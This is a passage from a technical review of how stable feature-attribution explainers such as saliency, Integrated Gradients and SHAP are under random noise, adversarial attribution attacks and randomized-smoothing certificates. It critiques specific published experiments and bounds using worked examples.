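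| Explainer | Auto MPG | MNIST | MNIST, ReLUs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | zero | plateau | zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | zero | plateau | zero |
| Gradient times input | agreement | plateau | agreement |
| Integrated Gradients | agreement | plateau | agreement |
| Occlusion | agreement | agreement | – |

"Agreement" means that the measured variance grew in proportion to σ², as predicted. The zeros on Auto MPG are also correct predictions, but they don't prove that the explanations are stable. Chiaburu and colleagues saw no spread in one car's horsepower score across 1,000 noisy copies, but a test of that size can miss a distant kink.

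Chiaburu and colleagues copied each greyscale MNIST image into three colour channels and added separate noise to each channel, whereas noise from a greyscale camera would be the same in all three. If the network is equally sensitive to the three channels, shared noise gives three times the first-order variance of separate noise with the same σ.

### Why the variance stops falling

On MNIST, the variance of the four gradient-based explainers was about as high at the smallest σ as at much larger ones. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that the variance saturates because ReLUs limit how sensitive the explanations are to noise. Removing the ReLUs removed the plateau, so they are clearly involved, but limited sensitivity can't explain why noise of one part in a million has such a large effect.

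The kink model is a better explanation, because the variance for an input exactly on a kink doesn't depend on the size of the noise. This is an inference, since Chiaburu and colleagues didn't measure how far their inputs were from kinks.

The steepness of their predictions supports this. They left some predicted lines off the plots for σ above 0.2 because the slopes were too high. If the small step $h$ in their Jacobian estimate crosses a jump of height $c$, the predicted variance is $c^2\sigma^2/h^2$. The true variance at the kink is $c^2/4$, so the prediction is too high whenever σ exceeds $h/2$, and this error alone makes the measurements seem to saturate.

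For the plateau to reach down to σ = 0.000001, the inputs must lie almost exactly on kinks. Kinks at random distances are not enough. Suppose there are $\lambda$ kinks per unit of distance, each with a jump of $c$, and the noise is small enough to reach only one of them. If $p(t)$ is the chance of crossing a kink at distance $t$, the average variance over many inputs is

$$\lambda c^2\int p(t)\big(1-p(t)\big)\,dt=\tfrac12\lambda c^2\,\mathbb{E}|\delta-\delta'|,$$

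where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are two independent draws of the noise. The average gap between two draws is proportional to σ. Cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.000001 would therefore cut the average variance by a factor of 100,000.

MNIST images might lie exactly on kinks in the network's function because their backgrounds are black. If the software represents black as 0, a first-layer unit connected only to black pixels outputs just its bias before activation. If that bias is zero, the unit is at its switching point, and even tiny noise turns it on half the time. The published saliency histograms are consistent with this explanation because they show the 100th pixel, which is in the fourth row of the image and normally black.

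But black pixels can't explain the plateaus for gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, so a black pixel's score is only the noise times a gradient, and its variance shrinks with σ². Representing black as −1 would remove this problem, but it would also move the units away from their switching points. The kink model therefore plausibly explains the plateaus for saliency and Guided Backpropagation, but the other two would require kinks that also affect bright pixels. Counting the ReLUs whose input on the clean image is within 0.000001 of zero would show whether such kinks exist.

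Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, is a less likely cause of the plateau. On a black background the neighbouring values are equal, so even tiny noise determines which of them receives the gradient. Removing the ReLUs wouldn't change this, yet it removed the plateau.

Occlusion had no plateau because it uses differences between predictions, and a ReLU network's predictions are continuous in its input. At a kink, the output of a ReLU under Gaussian noise is $\max(0,\delta)$, whose variance is $0.34\sigma^2$. The kink changes the constant, but the variance is still proportional to $\sigma^2$.

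Chiaburu and colleagues also saw plateaus for LIME and KernelSHAP, which they attribute to the explainers' random sampling. Using the same random seed for every run removes plateaus caused by sampling but not those caused by kinks, so a tester can tell the two apart.

### Noise in the weights

When Chiaburu and colleagues perturbed the networks' weights instead, the predictions agreed with the measurements for every explainer, on both datasets and at every σ. However, they perturbed only the weights of the final layer (64 in the car network and 640 in the digit network), and there the agreement follows almost entirely from algebra. If $a_h(x)$ are the activations of the last hidden layer, the output is

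$$f(x)=\sum_h w_h a_h(x)+b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_h w_h\frac{\partial a_h}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient is linear in the weights $w_h$, however many ReLUs the earlier layers contain. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and signed saliency are also linear in $w_h$, so first-order propagation is exact for these methods at any σ. Guided Backpropagation isn't linear in $w_h$ because it discards negative gradients, but it changes continuously with these weights.

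For the digit network, the argument holds only if the explainers were applied to the raw class scores. A softmax layer, which turns these scores into probabilities, would make the gradient nonlinear in the weights. Chiaburu and colleagues don't say which output they explained, but their other results suggest it was the raw scores. Without ReLUs, the raw scores are linear in the pixels, so their saliency is constant, which matches the zero variance in the table. The saliency of a probability would still vary. DEEL-AI's documentation for Xplique, the software library they used, also recommends removing the softmax layer.

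Since the attribution is linear in these weights, skewed or heavy-tailed noise with the same covariance would give it the same variance. Noise in earlier layers is a harder test because it moves the kinks, which can change which side of a kink an input is on.

### Laplace and salt-and-pepper noise

A few experiments have gone beyond Gaussian noise. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and measured the Pearson correlation between the clean and noisy attributions. They compared an ordinary ReLU network with networks trained to have less curvature. Their training methods were weight decay (which keeps the weights small), a smooth replacement for the ReLU called Softplus, and a penalty on the second derivatives. With Gaussian noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, the average correlations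 were:

| Explainer | Ordinary network | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Its high correlation isn't necessarily a strength. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which many explainers of this type failed tests of whether their attributions depend on the model's weights.

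These data also show how the change in the attribution grows with the noise. For small changes, one minus the correlation is roughly proportional to the attribution variance. Doubling the noise should therefore quadruple one minus the correlation if first-order propagation holds, double it if the images are at random distances from kinks, and leave it unchanged on a plateau. When the noise doubled from 0.5% to 1%, one minus the correlation for saliency rose from 0.27 to 0.43 in the ordinary network, a factor of 1.6. In a Softplus network with the penalty on second derivatives, it rose from 0.03 to 0.08, a factor of about 2.7. Both networks classified 86% of the images correctly. The ordinary network is closer to the random-kink prediction, and its factor may be below two because a correlation can't keep falling at the same rate.

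Dombrowski and colleagues repeated only the saliency experiments with Laplace noise and found the results "statistically very similar". They set the Laplace scale parameter equal to the Gaussian's standard deviation, which makes the Laplace noise's variance twice as large. A smooth, nearly linear explainer would have had twice the attribution variance under Laplace noise.

The random-kink formula predicts a much smaller difference. It depends on the noise only through the average gap between two draws, which is 33% larger for this Laplace noise than for the Gaussian. The ordinary network's average correlation was 0.57 with 1% Gaussian noise, and interpolating between its measured values suggests that increasing the noise by a third would lower it to about 0.5. A difference of this size would be easy to miss in the plots because they show the spread across images, which was 0.12 for this network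 at the highest Gaussian noise level. It might still be clear in the raw data, because the standard error of an average over 10,000 images is about 0.001.

The third kind of noise was salt-and-pepper. Dombrowski and colleagues kept it rare to avoid changing the classification, replacing only 3 of an image's 1,024 pixels at the lowest level. Its mean squared error there was still at least 25 times that of the Gaussian noise at the same nominal level. At the highest level, it was at least 5 times as large. The two kinds of noise therefore aren't matched by variance, and the mismatch varies by level.

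The training methods still made saliency more stable under salt-and-pepper noise, but Softplus and the penalty on second derivatives helped less than they did under Gaussian or Laplace noise. This is probably because the penalty reduces curvature at the training images, while salt-and-pepper noise can move a pixel across its whole range. The paper's theory bounds the change in the gradient by the largest curvature along the path to the noisy image times the length of that path, so low curvature near the clean image guarantees little when a pixel moves that far.

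### Missing values, permutations and attacks

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* covers more kinds of noise, but it mainly tests whether a model's uncertainty can predict unstable explanations. It measures epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited training data, by how much several versions of a model disagree. In a random forest, for example, this is the variance of the predictions across the trees. The experiments used five types of model on four tabular datasets of wines, dry beans, rice grains and proteins.

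The researchers perturbed up to 100 test rows per table with Gaussian noise, missing values (which they replaced with the feature's median) or permutation, which swaps feature values between rows. They used seven levels of each. For the neural networks, they also ran three standard attacks at three or four levels. These attacks are designed to change the prediction rather than to find the largest change in the attribution.

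At each level, they averaged Kendall's $\tau$ between the clean and noisy attributions and, separately, the epistemic uncertainty of the noisy inputs. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two averages across the levels and called the link strong if the correlation was below −0.6, which it usually was. But if stability falls and uncertainty rises at every step, the correlation is exactly −1, even if the rows with the least stable explanations aren't the uncertain ones. The threshold is also weak for the attacks because, with only three or four levels, a random ordering falls below −0.6 one time in six.

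The link was weakest under permutation, where it often missed the threshold. The researchers say this is because permutation isn't additive noise and breaks the relationship between the features and the target. This is plausible, since a swapped value is always realistic, so the versions of the model may still agree on the prediction even though the features now contribute differently.

The choice of levels may also have contributed. For features with variance 1 and a median close to the mean, the mean squared change per feature was approximately:

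| Perturbation | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Missing values | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Permutation | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The Gaussian noise covered a range of 40,000 to 1, while permutation covered only 25 to 1, which leaves less room for a clear trend. If the permuted fraction, which ran from 1% to 25%, refers to whole columns, even the highest level amounts to fewer than two of the seven rice features. The seven levels would then produce at most three different numbers of permuted columns.

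Permutation and missing values both produce noise that is far from Gaussian, and its shape changes with its level. If the features are Gaussian, the kurtosis of the permutation noise is 3 divided by the permuted fraction, so it falls from 300 at the lowest level to 12 at the highest. Replacing a missing value with the median can only move a high value down, which makes the noise skewed for any given row. This noise has a skewness of about 10 in magnitude and a kurtosis of 98 when 1% of values are missing, but a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1 when 50% are missing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the noise's shape from that of its size. The correlations also don't show which kind of noise changed the attributions most.

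The remaining tests used only Gaussian noise. In one, the researchers divided the test rows of three tables into groups with low, medium and high uncertainty and drew 50 rows from each. SHAP explanations were consistently least stable in the high group. This is better evidence than the correlations because it compares individual rows.

They then tested gating, which means not explaining the predictions with the highest uncertainty. They counted an explanation as stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7. Skipping the more uncertain half of the random forest's predictions gave these results:

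| Table | Stable without gating | Stable among those explained |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

The first column can be calculated from the published precision and recall. Gating worked very well for beans and rice but only modestly for wine. For a neural network explained by LIME, gating on the wine data lowered the average $\tau$ from 0.747 to 0.725.

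This test was meant to simulate errors of unknown size and nature, but it varied only their size. Gating might work less well for permuted features, where the link between uncertainty and stability was weakest.

### Comparing noise distributions at equal variance

No published experiment appears to have varied skewness or tail weight at equal variance across several explainers. Chiaburu and colleagues list the question as future work. Their experiment used five explainers but only one distribution, while Dombrowski and colleagues used non-Gaussian noise on only one explainer. Neither design can show whether explainers would rank the same under other distributions as they do under Gaussian noise.

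Theory suggests that the effect on averages could be small for gradient-based explainers. If kinks lie at random distances and the noise is small, the formula for the average variance gives these values relative to Gaussian noise with the same variance:

| Noise | Relative average variance |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.02 |
| Gaussian | 1 |
| Laplace | 0.94 |
| Exponential, centred | 0.89 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.85 |

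Heavy-tailed noise crosses distant kinks more often and nearby kinks less often. These effects largely cancel over many inputs but not for a single input, as the fivefold difference for the 9.7-tonne shipment showed. Averages alone could therefore suggest that the noise distribution hardly matters, even though it matters a great deal for some predictions.

Averages over ten inputs are too noisy to reveal such small differences anyway. If the variance has a standard deviation across inputs about equal to its mean, the average over ten inputs has a standard error of 32%. Detecting the 6% difference between Laplace and Gaussian noise would take about 2,200 inputs for each distribution, or fewer if both tests use the same inputs.

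For single inputs, a tester needs a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular distribution. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called MeTFA, which counts how many noisy copies of the input give a feature a score above a chosen threshold. If the feature's true median score were at the threshold, 16 or more of 20 scores would exceed it only 0.6% of the time. A feature that passes is significantly important under the noise used.

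MeTFA would not detect the difference between Gaussian and Student-t errors for the 9.7-tonne shipment, because the median saliency is 2 under both. Counting the draws in which the score jumps would work better. With a thousand draws of each, a typical result is one jump under Gaussian noise and seven under Student-t noise. If jumps were equally likely under both, at least seven of eight would come from Student-t noise only 3.5% of the time.

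## Experiments that search for the worst perturbation

Random noise seldom points in the direction that changes an attribution most, so some researchers search for that direction. An attribution attack solves the problem

$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(e(x),\,e(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ c(x+\delta)=c(x),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two attributions, $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $c$ is the predicted class.

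### Budget, prediction and objective

For 3 tonnes over 200 kilometres in the freight model, saliency scores distance at 3 and weight at 2. The shortest perturbation that makes the scores equal moves both inputs to 2.5 and has length 0.707. No attack with a budget of 0.70 can change this ranking, but one with a budget of 0.72 can. The smallest successful budget is therefore more informative than the result at a single budget.

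Keeping the prediction fixed makes the ranking only slightly harder to change. If the price has to stay at exactly 6, both inputs must move to $\sqrt6$, or 2.449, and the perturbation has length 0.711. Many attacks on classifiers fix only the predicted class, so the confidence could fall from 99% to 51%, and part of the change in the attribution would then reflect a real change in the output. Fixing the output itself is stricter. With Integrated Gradients and a fixed baseline, it also fixes the sum of the scores, so an attack can only redistribute them.

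The search usually follows the gradient of $D$. For the saliency of a ReLU network, this gradient is zero between kinks, so attackers replace each ReLU with Softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, during the search. They then test the perturbed input on the original network.

### Random signs as a baseline

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They tested saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing the network's activations with those on a reference input. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of mass of the scores as far as possible.

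As a baseline, they added or subtracted the full 8 at random for each value. This noise has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, and the greatest Euclidean length that the budget allows. Any extra damage from an attack must therefore come from its direction, not its size.

The random-sign baseline alone changed most of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. For all three explainers, less than 30% of them were still in the top 1,000 after the perturbation. Two unrelated rankings of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Both attacks reduced the overlap much further, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest explainer to attack. The two attacks had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the visible shape of the map more. Random signs left the overall shape largely intact, so a low overlap doesn't necessarily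 mean that the map highlights a different object.

The attacks were less effective on CIFAR-10 images, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the images' lower dimension. The $\sqrt{d/r}$ ratio supports this, but the experiment also used a different network and compared the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top pixels by chance.

Ghorbani and colleagues use the model $g(w^\top x)$ as their theoretical example. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$. Moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which grows with the number of features. The scores can therefore change a lot, but all by the same factor. Because Ghorbani and colleagues divide the scores by their sum before comparing them, the attribution for this model never changes. An attack can change the ranking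 only if the model has at least two such units with different weight vectors.

### Curvature and smoother activations

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, aimed for a particular map, such as giving a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. Their attack minimises

$$\lVert e(x')-e_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2,$$

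where $\gamma$ sets the weight on keeping the network's outputs fixed. They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six explainers on VGG-16, a convolutional network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets, and the images looked almost the same as the originals. However, the attack has no fixed budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attribution can change at a given perturbation size.

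The attack also worked on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, including on a CIFAR-10 network. However, this explainer was the most stable of five in the same group's later tests with Gaussian noise. An explainer can therefore be very stable under Gaussian noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output. If this surface bends sharply, a small move along it turns the gradient without changing the prediction. For a Softplus network, they prove that the unit-length gradient $n$ satisfies

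$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert\le\beta C\,d(p,q),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative once $\beta C d$ exceeds 2. That can happen quickly in a deep network, since the proof bounds the curvature with products of weight norms across layers.

Their remedy is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network with Softplus units and a small $\beta$. At the kink in the carrier's tariff, Softplus with $\beta=100$ per tonne gives weight a saliency of 2.14 at 9.97 tonnes and 4.86 at 10.03 tonnes. With $\beta=1$ the scores are 3.48 and 3.52, but the smoothed tariff charges 22.08 for 10 tonnes instead of 20, so these stable scores explain a different tariff from the carrier's.

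They prove that, for a network with one unit, this smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noise samples. They describe the noise as close to Gaussian, but the density in their theorem is logistic, which has slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian (its kurtosis is 4.2). In the tariff, $\beta=1$ corresponds to logistic noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 tonnes.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that even under this attack, smoothed explanations were much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad was about as robust but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

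### Max-sensitivity

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues introduced max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input is perturbed within a given distance. Testers often estimate it by taking the largest change among randomly drawn perturbations, which is usually far below the true maximum.

Suppose a score is equally sensitive to 1,000 features, and each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The typical estimates, as a share of the true maximum, are:

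| Draws | Random signs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 9% |

Uniform noise does worse because most of its values are well inside the limits. Estimates that use different numbers of draws or different distributions are therefore not comparable.

A random test can reverse the worst-case ranking of explainers even when it keeps the largest change from many draws. Suppose explainer A's score depends on one feature with a sensitivity of 100, and explainer B's on 1,000 features with a sensitivity of 1 each. The true maximum changes are $100\varepsilon$ for A and $1{,}000\varepsilon$ for B. The largest change in 100 uniform draws is typically $99\varepsilon$ for A and $49\varepsilon$ for B, so B looks twice as stable although its worst case is ten times as large.

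A gradient attack usually gets closer to the maximum, but it can stop at a local peak, so its result is also a lower bound. Only a certified bound gives an upper limit on the maximum.

### Attacks with the wrong objective

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared two attacks on saliency. One maximised the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed attributions. The other, a ranking attack, tried to push the top features below the rest. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed on top, counting the top 8 for the first three datasets, which are tabular, and the top 50 for the others. The last three columns show defences against the ranking attack.

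| Data | Ordinary network, distance attack | Ordinary network, ranking attack | Softplus | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Bank | 94.0 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| COMPAS | 99.7 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| MNIST | 64.0 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 81.1 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
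| BP (graphs) | 88.9 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

Chen and colleagues warn that an ineffective attack can give a false impression of robustness. Results on the graph data and COMPAS strongly support this, but the choice of attack made almost no difference on Adult and little on CIFAR-10.

The defences suggest that curvature is only part of the explanation. Softplus worked very well on the tables but barely helped elsewhere, while the curvature penalty did the opposite. A ranking also depends on the gaps between scores. To first order, the shortest perturbation that makes the scores of features $i$ and $j$ equal has length

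$$\frac{e_i-e_j}{\lVert J_i-J_j\rVert_2},$$

where $J_i$ and $J_j$ are rows of the Jacobian. For the freight model this is $1/\sqrt2$, the 0.707 found above. Reducing curvature makes the denominator smaller but doesn't help if the gap shrinks as well.

Chen and colleagues therefore train networks to have wider gaps as well as less curvature. On the ADHD dataset, this raised the percentage of top features kept from 45.5% to 71.6%. On the Bank dataset, training for wider gaps alone kept 100% of top features, compared with 80.4% when they also penalised curvature.

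### Do top-k measures exaggerate the damage?

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that top-$k$ overlap is too strict for images. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the overlap can fall sharply even though a person would see almost the same map. They report that, under the usual measures, random noise can look as strong as established attacks.

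Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel within $w$ rows and columns of it. If $S$ and $T$ are the top-$k$ sets before and after the perturbation, and $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within that distance of $S$, one version of the measure is

$$\frac{\lvert T\cap N_w(S)\rvert}{k}.$$

A second version swaps $S$ and $T$. They also propose choosing "diverse" top pixels, with no two within $w$ of each other. For one attacked photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap was 14%. It rose to 40% with $w=2$, and to 95% when the top pixels were also diverse.

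On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the top 100 pixels of Integrated Gradients overlapped by about 40% under attack, but their LENS score with $w=1$ was above 90%. Because these images have only 784 pixels, unrelated maps with randomly scattered top pixels would overlap by 13% and have a LENS score of about 68%.

The same problem affects their ImageNet results. With $k=1000$ and $w=3$, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels, and 1,000 randomly scattered squares cover 62% of a 224-by-224 image. The table shows the results for random-sign noise on an ordinary ResNet-50. Its last two columns rescale the scores so that 0% is the level for randomly scattered pixels and 100% is a perfect match.

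| Explainer | Top-k overlap | LENS | Overlap, rescaled | LENS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 38% | 79% | 37% | 44% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 28% | 37% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 71% | 25% | 24% |

Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from an easier measure. Real maps cluster around objects, which changes the chance level, so a tester should measure that level by comparing maps of unrelated images.

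Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps before and after a perturbation, and 70% of the answers agreed with LENS. Three of the four possible answers counted as agreement with LENS: the maps were the same, the maps were different but both relevant to the image, or the participant preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-$k$ overlap. If all four answers were equally likely, 75% would agree with LENS.

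Kamath and colleagues' attacks also targeted the ordinary overlap, so their LENS scores don't measure the worst case for LENS. When they attacked LENS directly, they did less damage to it than the original attack had, so the direct search must have missed the worst perturbation. They acknowledge that attacking these measures may need different methods.

Chen and colleagues defend top-$k$ overlap because people look mainly at a few important features, whereas Euclidean distance counts all features equally. That is a good argument against Euclidean distance, but it doesn't resolve the objection about small shifts. For images, LENS is a useful addition if the tester also reports its chance level. LENS makes little sense for most tables because their columns have no natural neighbours.

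### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can make saliency maps more stable under Gaussian noise and sometimes helps against attribution attacks. Kamath and colleagues found that it made Integrated Gradients more robust to attack on photographs of flowers, under both strict and local measures. Its benefit was less consistent on ImageNet. Under random-sign noise, it lowered the top-$k$ overlap from 38% to 17% for saliency and from 26% to 19% for Integrated Gradients, but raised it from 29% to 56% for DeepLIFT.

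In the table from Chen and colleagues, adversarial training uses perturbations that change the feature ranking instead of the prediction. It improved results on the graph data but made them much worse on the Adult dataset. They used a fast version that finds each perturbation in a single step. They say this version can be unstable, so these results may underestimate the method.

Bhusal and colleagues combined ordinary adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. They blur the output of an early layer with a three-by-three Gaussian filter, mix its channels with learned weights and add the result to the original output. The blur is meant to remove rapid fluctuations that make the gradient unstable. It raised the similarity of saliency maps under Gaussian noise beyond what adversarial training achieved. It also reversed some of the harm that adversarial training did to relative output stability:

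| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

These figures are for saliency, and lower is better. Smoothing removed about two-thirds of the harm on Fashion-MNIST and four-fifths on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the score with smoothing is 4.36 in the main results and 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. Ordinary training scored 4.25, between the two, so it is unclear whether the combined method was better or worse.

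The method also reduced accuracy on clean ImageNette images, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.6% to only 12.2% and 13.5%, respectively, so the networks still misclassified most attacked images.

Bhusal and colleagues tested the similarity of the maps with Gaussian noise rather than an attribution attack, so the improvement in similarity may not extend to the worst case. They used only convolutional networks and suggest testing transformers next.

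Training against attacks on the prediction may also fail to protect against the perturbations that change the attribution most. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the attribution fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for changes in the Grad-CAM map during adversarial training, but computes each perturbation by maximising the classification error, so the penalty doesn't necessarily cover the perturbations that change the map most.

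They also point out that a network can have stable attributions while relying on irrelevant features, such as the background. No stability test can detect this problem, since a map can highlight the same background before and after an attack. Their method therefore also trains the network's maps to match regions that a person would consider relevant.

### Is the explainer or the model unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude from their attacks that the explainers are broken. Saliency is the slope of the network at a given input. If two similar images have very different saliency maps, the slope differs between them, and an explainer that didn't show the difference would be wrong about the slope.

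The carrier's tariff shows the limits of this defence. The saliency of weight is 2 for a shipment of 9.99 tonnes and 5 for one of 10.01 tonnes. Both scores are correct, but they measure the effect of a tiny change in weight. A customer who wants to add a whole tonne would pay almost the same extra amount in either case, 4.97 for the first shipment and 5 for the second.

An explanation's vulnerability to attack also depends on the explainer, not just the model. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than saliency on the same network and images with the same budget. This doesn't make it the better explainer, because an explainer that gave every input the same map would resist every attack.

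To check whether the model's behaviour changed, a tester can remove the same features from the original and perturbed inputs and compare how much the prediction drops. Suppose an attack moves the highest attribution scores from a dog's head to the grass. If removing the head lowers the prediction by the same large amount in both images, and removing the grass has little effect in either, the new map is misleading about which parts of the image matter. If removing the grass from the perturbed image lowers the prediction more than removing the head does, the model's behaviour has changed and the attribution should have changed too.

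## Guarantees under Gaussian, uniform and discrete noise

Attacks can miss the worst perturbation, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change an attribution by more than a stated bound. Most certificates for attributions rely on randomised smoothing, which replaces an output with its average or majority vote over random noise.

### From noise to a guarantee

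Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes to the weight of a 9.7-tonne shipment in the carrier's tariff leaves the saliency of weight at 2 in 99.87% of draws, so the majority vote is 2. How far can the weight move before the vote could change?

Suppose the tester knows only the probability $p$ that a noisy copy gives the majority answer. Many functions are consistent with that $p$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, the one that loses its majority fastest when the input moves by $\delta$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability falls to

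$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Every other function does at least as well, so the vote can't change while

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For the 9.7-tonne shipment, $R$ is 0.3 tonnes, which equals the distance to the kink at 10 tonnes. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including adversarial ones, and requires no assumptions about the model.

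In practice the tester has to estimate $p$ from samples, which reduces the certified radius. If 100 draws all give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.933, so the certified radius is 0.15 tonnes.

### Why the noise determines the norm

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines randomized smoothing for any noise distribution and notes that Gaussian noise is "by no means a requirement". The guarantee depends on how much the noise around $x$ overlaps with the noise around $x+\delta$. For independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the overlap depends only on the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so the certificate covers a Euclidean ball.

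For independent Laplace noise with scale $b$, moving the input changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\lVert\delta\rVert_1/b}$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. The certificate therefore covers all perturbations with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1<b\log\frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

With $p=0.99$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the Laplace certificate allows a change of $2.77\sigma$ in a single feature, compared with $2.33\sigma$ for Gaussian noise. If the change is spread equally over 100 features, the Laplace certificate covers a change of Euclidean length only $0.28\sigma$, while the Gaussian one still covers $2.33\sigma$. Laplace noise is therefore better against an adversary who changes a few features a lot.

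Uniform noise can certify a radius smaller than the distance to the kink. With a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, it changes the weight by at most 0.173 tonnes, so it never moves the 9.7-tonne shipment across the kink 0.3 tonnes away, and $p=1$. But the draws contain no information about weights beyond 9.873 tonnes, so the certified radius is only 0.173 tonnes.

### Uniformly smoothed attributions

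*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages an attribution over uniform noise in a ball of radius $r$ around the input. If the input moves by $\varepsilon$, the ball moves with it. Points in both balls contribute equally to both averages, so only points in exactly one ball can change the result. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball, $V_U$ the total volume that lies in exactly one of the two, and $M$ an upper limit on the attribution's length. The smoothed attribution $h$ then changes by at most $a=MV_U/V_S$.

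That step is sound, and it requires no smooth activations or second derivatives. Wang and Kong go on to claim that the cosine similarity between the smoothed attributions before and after the perturbation is at least

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+a^2}} .$$

For a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, the reported bound rises from 0.30 at $r=0.5$ to 0.51 at $r=3.5$ for an ordinary network, and from 0.41 to 0.64 for one trained to have stable attributions. On ImageNet it rises only from 0.26 to 0.30.

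However, the formula isn't a valid lower bound. It assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to $h$, but a change that points partly backwards turns $h$ further. The correct minimum is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\lVert h\rVert^2}$ if $a<\lVert h\rVert$. For larger $a$, the attribution can reverse completely.

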